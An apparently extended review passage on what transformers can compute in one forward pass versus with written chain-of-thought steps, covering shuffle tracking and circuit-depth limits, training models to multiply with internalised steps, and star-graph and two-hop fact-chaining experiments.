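In the other direction, Li and colleagues prove that if a family of circuits solves a problem with T gates, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing about T steps, one for each gate. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, 0 and 1. Its first gate reverses the first input, and its second gate takes the AND of the second input and the first gate's output. In one forward pass, the transformer looks up the first input, reverses it and writes 1. In the next, it looks up the second input and the 1 it has just written, and writes their AND, which is 1. Each written bit re-enters at layer 1, so the fixed number of layers doesn't limit how deep the circuit can be.

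Updating the order of five cards after one shuffle takes a fixed number of gates, so n shuffles need a number of steps proportional to n. A much shorter chain of thought doesn't help. If a transformer writes only ten bits before its answer, there are 1,024 possible texts, and a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. In general, a transformer that takes a number of steps proportional to log n stays within TC<sup>0</sup>. With 100 written bits there are about 10<sup>30</sup> texts, which is far too many to try.

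The theorem shows that suitable transformers exist, but not that training finds them. It allows a different network for every input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the network's position codes. So Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on shuffles of five objects, for a million training steps with 64 new examples in each. Some networks learned to write the order after every shuffle. Others answered directly, but in training they had to predict the order after each shuffle at the matching position in the input. They got the same information about the steps as the first group but couldn't write a step down and read it back.

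The networks that wrote steps solved the task once they had more than a few layers. The others mostly placed about 20% of the objects correctly, no better than picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. The advantage of writing steps therefore didn't come only from extra training signal.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, put numbers on the effect of depth. They used only the 60 even shuffles of five objects, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce, so a blind guess at the overall result is right 1.7% of the time. Their direct-answer networks also had the partial results as training targets. The researchers measured how far into a list a network could still give the correct running result:

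| Layers | Shuffles tracked in one forward pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

For the networks with two and four layers, this number stayed about the same regardless of the list's length. On lists of 64 shuffles, the eight-layer network gave the right final result 88.6% of the time, while the four-layer network's accuracy collapsed. Four-layer networks that wrote every partial result were right 100% of the time on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

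In another test, He and colleagues trained networks to write only some of the partial results, at regular intervals, and these networks never did better than chance. The theorems don't predict this. Writing every second result still gives a chain of thought that grows with the list, and a four-layer network is deep enough to combine two shuffles in one pass. Training probably failed to find a solution that the network could have carried out, a problem that also occurs with long multiplication.

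### Combining shuffles in pairs

With eight layers, a network that made one update per layer could track eight shuffles but not 110. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs far fewer layers. It combines neighbouring shuffles first and applies the result to the cards only at the end.

To merge two shuffles, apply the second to the digits of the first as if they were cards. Applying 51324 to the digits of 23154 gives 42135, a single shuffle with the same effect as both. With eight shuffles, four merges can happen at the same time, then two, then one:

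| Round | Shuffles left |
|---|---|
| Start | 23154, 51324, 14253, 35412, 41532, 53142, 34521, 21534 |
| 1 | 42135, 23514, 25431, 43152 |
| 2 | 21543, 34215 |
| 3 | 54123 |

The final merged shuffle turns ABCDE into EDABC, the same result as doing all eight in turn. The method works because shuffles can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in sequence. It takes seven merges, about as much work as going through the list, but only three rounds. It takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for a million.

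Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this for any process with a limited number of states, using a number of layers proportional to log T for T steps. The network doesn't need to be especially wide, but its activations have to represent what a stretch of the process would do from any starting point, not just the state the process has reached.

For many processes even fewer layers are enough. Two layers can track someone who walks along a corridor and stays put whenever a move would run into a wall, however long the corridor and the list of moves. Liu and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers works whenever the process breaks down into counters and simple memory cells, although the network may have to be extremely wide. Shuffles of four cards break down this way but shuffles of five don't, so a fixed number of layers isn't enough for five cards unless TC<sup>0</sup> and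 NC<sup>1</sup> are equal.

Training doesn't always find such a method when one exists. He and colleagues compared the even shuffles with two other tasks that also have 60 possible answers, using lists of 128 items and no written steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Best possible in a fixed number of layers | Trained four-layer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial with 60 positions | 100 | 100 |
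| Even shuffles of four objects, plus a dial with 5 positions | 100 | 25 |
| Even shuffles of five objects | 1.7, if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ | 1.7 |

On the middle task, the networks learned the part of the answer that depends only on counting. This narrows the 60 possibilities to four. A random guess among those four would be right 25% of the time, which matches the networks' score. A fully correct shallow method exists, but the networks didn't learn it.

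Learned shortcuts can also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers with ordinary training learned shortcuts for a wide variety of processes. However, the transformers did poorly on inputs unlike the training data, including sequences of unfamiliar lengths. When training gave less information about the intermediate states, they also did worse than recurrent networks, which update a state one item at a time.

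The two-cup game suggests how this can happen. One layer can add up all the swaps and then convert the total into "odd" or "even". If the training games had at most 40 swaps, no training example showed the network that 57 is odd. A step-by-step tracker only needs the rule for a single swap, which appears thousands of times in training. Liu and colleagues steered transformers towards the step-by-step method by training them to write out the states and attend mostly to recent tokens.

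Merrill and Sabharwal returned to depth in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), which treats the number of layers as something that can grow with the input. They show that growth proportional to log n is enough for tracking shuffles and also for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. Each doubling of the list then costs only a fixed number of extra layers, while a chain of thought that records every shuffle doubles in length. (How much of their depth language models really use is a matter for the section on chains of links.)

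### How far the limits reach

The impossibility result means that a given transformer must fail at some length as the list of shuffles grows, but it doesn't identify that length. If the 60-layer model from the first section could do one round of merging per layer, it would have enough depth for 2<sup>60</sup> shuffles, or about a billion billion. A round may well take several layers, but the ten swaps that GPT-4.1 couldn't follow need only four rounds.

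He and colleagues saw a similar failure at short lengths when they gave Qwen3 models the even-shuffle task in words. Each prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed several rotations, and gave the result of each rotation from every orientation. Without a chain of thought, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were right at most 3% of the time, even with only four rotations. They did equally badly on the two other tasks from the table, for which shallow methods exist, so the theorem can't explain these failures.

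Even when it wrote out the steps, the largest of these models was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight.

The theorem also concerns methods that are right on every input. A guess can be useful without always being right, and some problems may be hard for shallow circuits on only a few rare inputs. He and colleagues therefore ask what average accuracy the best shallow circuit can reach on a task, and they call this the task's ceiling. A problem that no shallow circuit can solve completely can still have a ceiling close to 100%.

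This isn't possible for shuffles if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ. Suppose a shallow circuit gave the right final order on 60% of random lists. In any list, however hard for the circuit, we can insert a random shuffle followed by its inverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles. These cancel, so the final order stays the same. We also add one more random shuffle at the end, which we later undo in the answer.

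Merging each inserted shuffle with the original one beside it gives a list of the original length that looks completely random, so the circuit has a 60% chance of getting it right. Repeating this several hundred times with different random shuffles and taking the most common answer would almost always give the correct order. All of this fits into a fixed number of levels, so the circuit could be turned into one that solves the whole problem, which is impossible if the classes differ.

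For the 60 even shuffles, He and colleagues rely on a stronger 2013 result by Miles and Viola. Under the same assumption, no shallow circuit can identify the overall shuffle of a long enough list with a success rate noticeably better than one in 60. With all 120 shuffles, counting the odd ones helps a little because it reveals whether the overall shuffle is even or odd. That halves the possible answers and raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in 120 to one in 60.

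Checking a list of the order after each shuffle is easier than producing it. Given the full list, a shallow circuit can check every entry at once, using the previous entry and the shuffle that followed it. Given only the final order, like only the final cup in the shell game, the circuit would have to track the shuffles itself. A paper by He and colleagues applies this to models that grade another model's reasoning in a single pass. Such a grader can check small steps, but not a step that leaves out a long calculation.

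*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends the argument from shuffles to many important problems, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation, and sequential decision-making. It holds that these problems are inherently serial, so adding parallel computation will not be enough to solve them. On this view, designers of models and hardware should also increase serial computation.

One objection is that nobody knows how many practical problems resemble shuffles. He and colleagues say the ceiling is unknown for the two sets of mathematics problems they tested, so a model could score low without written steps because it lacks depth or because it never learned the right method. The hypothesis also groups problems that need very different amounts of depth. Shuffles are a standard example of a serial problem, yet twenty rounds are enough to track a million of them.

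Repeated squaring is a better example of a process that seems to allow no such shortcut. For example, we can start with 3 and square it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The first four results are 9, 4, 16 and 25. Li and colleagues explain that cryptographers assume that, for suitable large numbers in place of 77, no amount of parallel computation reaches the nth result much faster than doing the n squarings one by one.

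Even this process has a shortcut for anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. They can work out from the factors that the results repeat every four squarings, so the hundredth is the same as the fourth, 25. Cryptographers choose numbers whose factors are too hard to find, and without the factors the only known way to get the result is to do every squaring.

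## Multiplying long numbers in one go

The depth limit on long shuffles doesn't apply to multiplication. Fixed-depth circuits that can count can also multiply numbers of any length, so the theory doesn't rule out a transformer giving the product without writing any steps. Many trained models still fail to multiply four-digit numbers, and the cause must lie in what they learned.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

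Multiplying 12 × 34 in written steps takes three lines: 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then 48 + 360 = 408. A model that answers directly has to produce the digits of 408 without those lines. It could do this by working out each digit separately.

Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0. Then 12 has a<sub>0</sub> = 2 and a<sub>1</sub> = 1, and 34 has b<sub>0</sub> = 4 and b<sub>1</sub> = 3. For digit k of the product, the running sum is

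t<sub>k</sub> = (the sum of all a<sub>i</sub> × b<sub>j</sub> with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of t<sub>k</sub> goes into the answer, and whatever stands in front of it is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

- t<sub>0</sub> = 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0.
- t<sub>1</sub> = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 0 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- t<sub>2</sub> = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4.

Longer numbers follow the same rule. This is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

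| Digit, from the right | Products of two digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Computing digit 3 takes four products, plus a carry that depends on six others. The digits at the ends are much easier. The last one takes only 1 × 5. The first one depends in principle on all 16 products, but most of them hardly matter, because the full product lies between 8300 × 5000 and 8400 × 5100 and so must start with a 4.

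In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers and measured its accuracy on each digit of the product. It got the last digit right every time and the first digit 91% of the time, but the six digits in the middle only 9–14% of the time, about as often as random guesses would be right. They then used multipliers such as 40,007, where only the first and last digits vary, so that the two rows of the long multiplication overlap in just two columns. Accuracy was 29% and 40% in those columns and at least 85% in all the others.

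### Early failures

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) simply asked GPT-4 to multiply two numbers. It was right 59% of the time when both numbers had three digits, 5% of the time when both had four, and never when both had five.

One possible reason was a lack of practice. To test this, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers but no intermediate steps. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Extending the training to 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, didn't improve its accuracy on the larger problems. GPT-3 also failed on them when it was trained on written-out steps.

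To find out what GPT-3 had learned, Dziri and colleagues split each multiplication into sub-calculations. For 7 × 49 these include 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which together give 343. The sub-calculations in problems the model solved had appeared in its training data much more often than those in problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that it was matching familiar pieces and hadn't learned a general rule. This is only a correlation, and a model that had partly learned the rule might also do best on the sub-calculations most common in its training data. But the researchers also found that on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after written steps that contained at least one mistake, so in those cases the model can't have got its answer just by following the steps.

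The models had also learned the shortcuts for the ends of the product. Even their wrong answers often had the right first and last digits and the right number of zeros at the end.

Dziri and colleagues add that errors compound over many steps. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81, so if the error rate per step is fixed, failure becomes almost certain as the numbers grow. This applies to written steps as well as silent ones, and how long the numbers can get before a model becomes unreliable depends on how low training can push the error rate.

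Some models can now multiply two four-digit numbers in one go with few errors. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, switched reasoning off and put ten solved examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the products right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model.

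*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes on seven multiplication problems, each tried five times. The longest problem had nine-digit factors. Models like these usually reason before they reply, so they may have worked through intermediate steps. The longest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is also well known, so they could have memorized the answer.

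Companies rarely publish how their models learned arithmetic. Experiments with small networks are more informative, because researchers control exactly what goes into the training.

### Taking the written steps away

Final-answer training marks only the answer and gives the model no feedback on the steps. A model can instead learn to write out the steps first and then learn to answer without writing them, so that the steps become internalised.

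Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, did this by distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower process, in this case activations. A teacher network learned to write out the steps. A student network then learned to give the answer from the question and some of the teacher's activations, one set of numbers from each layer. A third network learned to predict those activations from the question alone, which made the teacher unnecessary. Finally, the researchers joined the student to the third network and trained them together on the answers. On products of two five-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, from 2% to 96%.

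A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs only one network. It first learns to write all the steps, and then the researchers delete them from the training examples a little at a time. For 12 × 34, with every number written backwards so that the units come first, the examples change like this:

| Stage | Steps the network still writes | Answer |
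|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the network has to produce the 4 of 48 without having written the 8. Each stage adds only slightly to the work the network must do without writing it down.

The training is unstable. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, and when they tried sixteen, the network never recovered. Even with eight, accuracy sometimes fell to zero for a while. Deleting a few extra tokens ahead of schedule in about 2% of cases helped by making the change to the next stage less abrupt. Deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones, and the network has only a few positions left in which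 to compute them.

These are the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, in percent of products correct:

| Digits in each factor | Written steps | Final-answer training | Internalised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

The column for written steps is also relevant to the argument about compounding errors. A nine-digit problem takes about 246 tokens of steps. A score that rounds to 100% on 1,000 test problems allows at most five failures, so the network made at most one fatal error per 49,000 tokens or so. Errors would still build up on long enough numbers, but nine digits is far below that length.

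The network answered nine-digit problems 11 times as fast with internalised steps as with written ones. Internalising the steps takes a lot of extra training, because deleting 246 tokens, eight at a time, requires 31 passes through 808,000 examples. At eleven digits, the network could no longer internalise all the steps. With some steps still written, it was right more than 70% of the time and four times as fast as with the full written solution.

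The same method did much worse on GSM8K, the school word problems from the prompting experiments. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, scored 68% with written steps, 38% with final-answer training and 51% with internalised steps. Phi-3 3.8B scored 74%, 28% and 31%, so internalising the steps improved on final-answer training by only three percentage points.

A likely reason is that the steps vary more in word problems. Long multiplication always has the same steps in the same order, while every word problem needs its own plan. Even a simple sum can have two correct solutions. In an example from the 2023 paper, someone adding 30 history books and 25 literature books can write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and a network that learns to predict the average of the two activations matches neither. The length of the steps can't be the reason, because the solution to a word problem in these experiments was a short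 list of equations, typically about 24 tokens, a tenth of what a nine-digit multiplication needs.

### One network, trained in two ways

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the smallest case in which internalised steps succeed and final-answer training fails. They arrived at four-digit factors and a transformer with only two layers. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products, once with each method. With internalised steps it got 100% of the test problems right, and with final-answer training less than 1%. A 12-layer network with final-answer training also stayed below 1%. (GPT-2 Small did better in the table above, with 29%, but it had already learned from ordinary text and had ten times as many products to practise on.)

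The failing network still got about 81% of individual digits correct. It learned the leftmost digit and the two rightmost almost immediately, and the third from the right some time later. It never learned the other four, which are 1779 in 41,779,965. The 12-layer network also failed to learn those four.

Bai and colleagues then changed single digits in the question and measured how the scores for each digit of the answer changed. In the successful network, every digit of the question affected the answer digits that depend on it, while in the failing network some of these effects on the middle digits were missing.

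They also worked out how the successful network multiplies with only two layers. Each layer has four attention heads, parallel units that each combine information from different earlier positions. In the first layer, a head typically combines just two digits, one from each factor, and stores a representation of their product in the activations at the position being processed. Before the network writes each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer read the positions that hold the products needed for that digit.

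The hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 depends on 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, plus the carry from the tens. The model stores 3×5 at the position of the multiplier's units digit, and 3×1 and 1×0 at the position of the multiplier's hundreds digit. It stores the products that determine the carry at the position of the first answer digit. The second layer collects all of these products.

The carry needs this storage because it doesn't appear in the answer. After a running sum of 49, the network writes only the 9, so the next forward pass can't read the 4 from the text. Bai and colleagues could recover the running sums from the successful network's activations with a simple linear formula, but the same formula was much less accurate on the failing network.

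This suggested a repair. They trained the two-layer network without any written steps but made two of its heads predict the running sum at every digit of the answer (5, 16, 19, 49 and so on in the example). The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, became

loss = ordinary loss on the answer + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)<sup>2</sup>

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The network now got 99% of the products right. It learned the digits at both ends first and then worked inwards.

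Training on the running sums still gives the network a signal about the intermediate steps, in its activations instead of in text, so it isn't training on final answers alone. Someone also has to know in advance which intermediate result matters, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is specific to multiplication.

The ordinary loss may not have led to the same solution because the parts of that solution are useful only together. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which should make the answers slightly better. For digit 3, a network could have all four products and still be wrong most of the time, because the carry can be anything from 0 to 26. Getting the carry right doesn't help much without the products either. There may be no small change that improves the middle digits, so the network stops getting better at them.

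### Better data instead of steps

Final-answer training can work after all if the examples are suitable. Shen and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 300,000 products, with no steps and no extra loss, and changed only how they wrote the numbers. They added zeros in front so that all factors had the same length, and they reversed the digits of the answer. These are the four formats, with the accuracy each gave on two five-digit numbers:

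| Format | How it shows 73866 × 1001 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73866 * 1001 # 73939866 | 1% |
| Reversed answer | 73866 * 1001 # 66893937 | 2% |
| Added zeros | 73866 * 01001 # 0073939866 | 59% |
| Both | 73866 * 01001 # 6689393700 | 100% |

The added zeros always keep the hundreds digit in the same place and turn a short problem into a long one in which most of the products are zero. What the network learns from 3 × 4 then applies directly to longer numbers. Reversing the answer lets the network start with the easy units digit and use each digit it has written to work out the next.

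Shen and colleagues used both changes to train the network on factors of up to 15 digits. It was almost perfect up to 12 digits and got 84% of the products of two 15-digit numbers right. Memorization can't explain this, because only about 1,300 of the training examples had two 15-digit factors, out of nearly 10<sup>30</sup> possible pairs. But they tested only lengths that were also in the training data, which is an easier test than the one GPT-3 failed. When they raised the maximum to 20 digits, the results for large numbers were poor, though they hadn't tuned the training.

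Qiu and colleagues found in 2024 that the mix of examples can matter more than the format. A deeper network got 1.6% of five-digit products right with answers in the normal order and 8.7% with reversed answers. When they added more easy problems, in which the multiplier has only one nonzero digit, the deeper network got 64.9% right in the normal order and 99.9% with reversed answers. Each column in a problem like 57,257 × 400 contains a single product, so a network can learn products and carries from these problems before it has to add several products in a column.

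A later paper by Qiu, Li and colleagues, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), compares extra layers with written steps. A one-layer network that wrote out the steps got 80.2% of five-digit products right, and a deeper network that answered directly got 79.1%. When the answer's digits were written in reverse order, the scores were 99.6% and 99.9%. At this size, extra layers worked about as well as written steps. The deeper network's scores match the 2024 results with added easy problems, so it was probably trained on them too.

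A network may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find. Bai and colleagues used two kinds of training on the same two-layer architecture and the same products of four-digit numbers, and only one produced a network that multiplied correctly. A model's failure to answer directly is therefore weak evidence about what transformers can do. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks, while noting that multiplication belongs to a class of problems they can express. The later experiments show that the limit Dziri and colleagues found at four and five digits came from the training.

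It's much harder to show that a network can't learn something than that it can. An experiment can only rule out the combination of data, format and loss it tested, and in this case adding a few zeros in front of the numbers accounted for most of the difference in results.

### Whether silent multiplication is a guess

A network that multiplies the digits, adds the products and passes on the carry is doing what the first section calls latent reasoning, not guessing in any ordinary sense. The user sees only the final answer.

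But gradually deleting the steps led the network to a different method from the one it was taught, one that is exact and needs far fewer steps in a row. The written solution multiplies 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time and keeps a total, which takes about 46 tokens. A two-layer network that writes eight digits has at most 16 stages in a row. It multiplies the digits in parallel in the first layer and adds the products by column in the second. Deng and colleagues make a similar point about their nine-digit network, whose 12 layers are far fewer than the steps in the written solution. Multiplication allows this because most of its parts don't depend on one another. Word problems often need one result before the next calculation can start, which may be another reason why internalising their steps worked so poorly.

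But a shallow method has a fixed capacity, and the numbers can always get longer. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the distant connections that make the middle digits hard come from writing numbers in a line and processing them in one go. He arranges two binary numbers as a grid and trains a tiny network, with 321 parameters, to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network multiplied 50 test pairs of 4,096-digit binary numbers without a mistake.

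The grid already contains all the products of single digits, so the network only has to align them, add them and carry, which takes 4,106 rounds of updates for the longest numbers. It handles numbers of any length because it applies the rule as many times as needed instead of answering in one go. Transformers learned the single update perfectly on the same grid, but failed when they had to apply it repeatedly on larger grids.

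No one has traced the method of Shen and colleagues' 15-digit network in this way. But the network must be calculating, because rules of thumb wouldn't get all 24 digits of a product right, and the training set covered far too few of the possible multiplications for memorised answers to explain the results.

Ordinary language models may fall somewhere in between. *Close enough?* (2026) examined the wrong answers of several small ones. In one set of simple products, which a model got right about two-thirds of the time, a wrong tens digit was still correctly odd or even in 94% of cases. Random wrong digits would be correctly odd or even four times in nine. On products of two three-digit numbers, where accuracy was 26.5%, the figure for the hundreds digit was 91%. Gemma didn't show this pattern. Where it does occur, the model has worked out whether the digit is odd or even but not which digit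 it is. Such mistakes are hard to notice, since a product with the right length, the right first and last digits and a wrong digit in the middle looks like a correct one.

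## Following a chain of links

Following a chain of links is harder to do in parallel than long multiplication, most parts of which a shallow network can compute at the same time. To say where someone's spouse was born, for example, a model first has to work out who the spouse is. Researchers can set the exact length of such a chain, so it is a good way to measure how many dependent steps a model can take in one forward pass.

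### A route that is easiest to find backwards

A star graph has a central point and several branches of the same length. This one has three branches with three points each:

```
      12 -- 4 -- 9
     /
    7 -- 3 -- 15 -- 1
     \
      8 -- 2 -- 11
```

The model gets the connections as a list of pairs in random order (15 1, 7 12, 2 11, 3 15, 4 9, 7 8, 12 4, 7 3, 8 2) instead of the drawing. It is also given a start, 7, and a goal, 1, and has to name the first point after 7 on the route to 1.

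Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used this task because it offers no clue near the start. The branches are equally long and the numbers are random, so guessing between 12, 3 and 8 is right one time in three. Working back from the goal shows that 1 appears with 15, 15 with 3, and 3 with 7, so the answer is 3. This graph has a depth of three, and each extra point per branch adds one link. The researchers left out graphs of depth two, where the answer is just the point next to the goal.

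Depth here means the number of links, not the number of layers a network needs. In principle, a network could cover eight links in three rounds by repeatedly merging neighbouring pairs, as it can with shuffles.

### How many links training can discover

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and marked only the first point of the route. No model could learn the procedure on short branches and then extend it to longer ones. They began at depth three and increased the depth until training failed:

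| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters. Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many and gained only two links.

Increasing the small network's layers from eight to 16 or 32 didn't get it past depth three, so a shortage of layers wasn't the problem. During training, the network first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing among the branches. Then it either jumped suddenly to near-perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. This resembles the trouble with the middle digits of a product, but in a purer form, because tracing only part of the chain doesn't improve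 the network's accuracy at all. For example, knowing that 15 comes before 1 doesn't help it choose between 12, 3 and 8.

The limits in the table are less sharp than they look. At depth five, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four or five branches but was at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five or ten branches but not those with four. Fewer branches shouldn't be harder, so luck in training probably plays a part. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples because of cost. The researchers can't rule out that more data would help, though they doubt it because the failures are so abrupt.

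Models could follow longer chains than they could learn from. Models trained directly on depths six, seven and eight did no better than guessing, but the best models trained at depth five stayed above chance on graphs up to depth eight. On graphs deeper than its training depth, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were points on the correct branch other than the first one. In the drawing, that would be like answering 15 instead of 3. The model had apparently worked back from the goal and stopped too soon. The small transformer's attention fits this explanation, since its early layers attend to the goal and its later layers to points closer to the start.

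When Xu and colleagues taught the models to write the route back from the goal, every language model learned to solve graphs of depth twenty, the deepest tested, in about 20 training updates. Gradually removing the written steps, as in the multiplication experiments, let the small transformer solve graphs up to depth six, but only those with two branches.

### Better than chance is not the same as reliable

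Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4 this way, so they switched its reasoning off and put three solved examples in the prompt. They report that it reached depth seven and failed at depth eight.

A model has "reached" a given depth if guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 100,000 tries, and it needs to do this for only one of the five branch counts. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, guessing gets about 10 right and 26 is enough to pass, so a model can pass while getting about three-quarters of the answers wrong.

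This matters a lot for GPT-5.4 but hardly at all for the models with special training, which nearly always either got almost everything right or did no better than chance. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at depth four, but its accuracy fell to 80–94% at depth five and 42–84% at depth six, depending on the number of branches. Its guesses could therefore replace the written steps only up to about four links.

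The same criterion can also be too strict. Xu and colleagues put GPT-5.4's limit without examples at depth five, but at depth six it still scored above chance for all five branch counts, which is very unlikely to be luck. With ten branches, it got 25 graphs right, one short of passing.

### Mixing short chains with long ones

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reported that transformers failed completely on star graphs, which seemed to contradict another earlier study. The networks were trained to write the whole route from the start with the correct earlier points already in the input, so they could read every point after the first from the list of connections without planning. Xu and colleagues add that Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't examine shallow graphs, where Xu's team found some success.

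In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on a mix of shallow and deep problems. The networks could look ahead at least 15 steps in one forward pass with almost no mistakes. Each extra link repeats the same operation, so a network that has learned to go back one link can build on that to go back two, and then three.

The five-link ceiling therefore applies to one way of training, in which the model is graded only on its final answer and every example has the same number of links. Ordinary text contains chains of many lengths, so the ceiling is a poor estimate of what a model could learn from such text. The ceiling does show how hard it is for a model to learn a long procedure from final answers alone, without easier examples to build on.

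Xu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the limit would suddenly disappear in the strongest models. No one appears to have published star-graph results for GPT-6 Astra, but a similar test suggests a large jump. The test is one of 43 benchmarks for answers without a chain of thought in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model must follow a chain of lookups and answer in a single token. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 was right 63% of the time, while Astra was right on all 1,000 questions, including those with ten links.

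### Questions with a missing name

The prompt contains every link in a star graph, but to answer a factual question, a model usually has to recall the links from memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The two links are that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Language models often can recall both facts but still get such a question wrong when they have to answer directly. This is called the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to work by Press and colleagues in 2023.

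A correct answer doesn't prove that the model first identified Lennon. Many pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model may have learned to associate them directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. One of the remaining questions asks, in effect, which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The best models combined the facts successfully 80% of the time when the missing link was a country, but 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the Olympics question.

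According to a summary by Pan and colleagues, the same group found that a model's activations contain a representation of the missing link when it combines two facts, but not when it uses a shortcut. Some models have both routes. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a two-step mechanism working alongside a direct association.

### Why the second fact has to sit in a later layer

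Transformers seem to store many facts in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a model retrieves in layer 20 that Lennon performed "Imagine", but stores the name of his wife in layer 10. By the time it has retrieved Lennon's name, layer 10 has already run. A direct answer works only if the second fact is in a later layer than the first. If the model writes out the first step, the order doesn't matter, because "Lennon" enters the next pass at layer 1.

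Biran and colleagues found evidence for this in a 2024 experiment, which Pan and colleagues describe. In many of the wrong answers, the model had found the middle link, but too late to use it. The researchers copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could run again with the link available. This corrected many of the errors. Earlier in 2024, Yang and colleagues found a different failure in Llama 2 models, which reliably recalled the middle link but often didn't apply it to the second fact.

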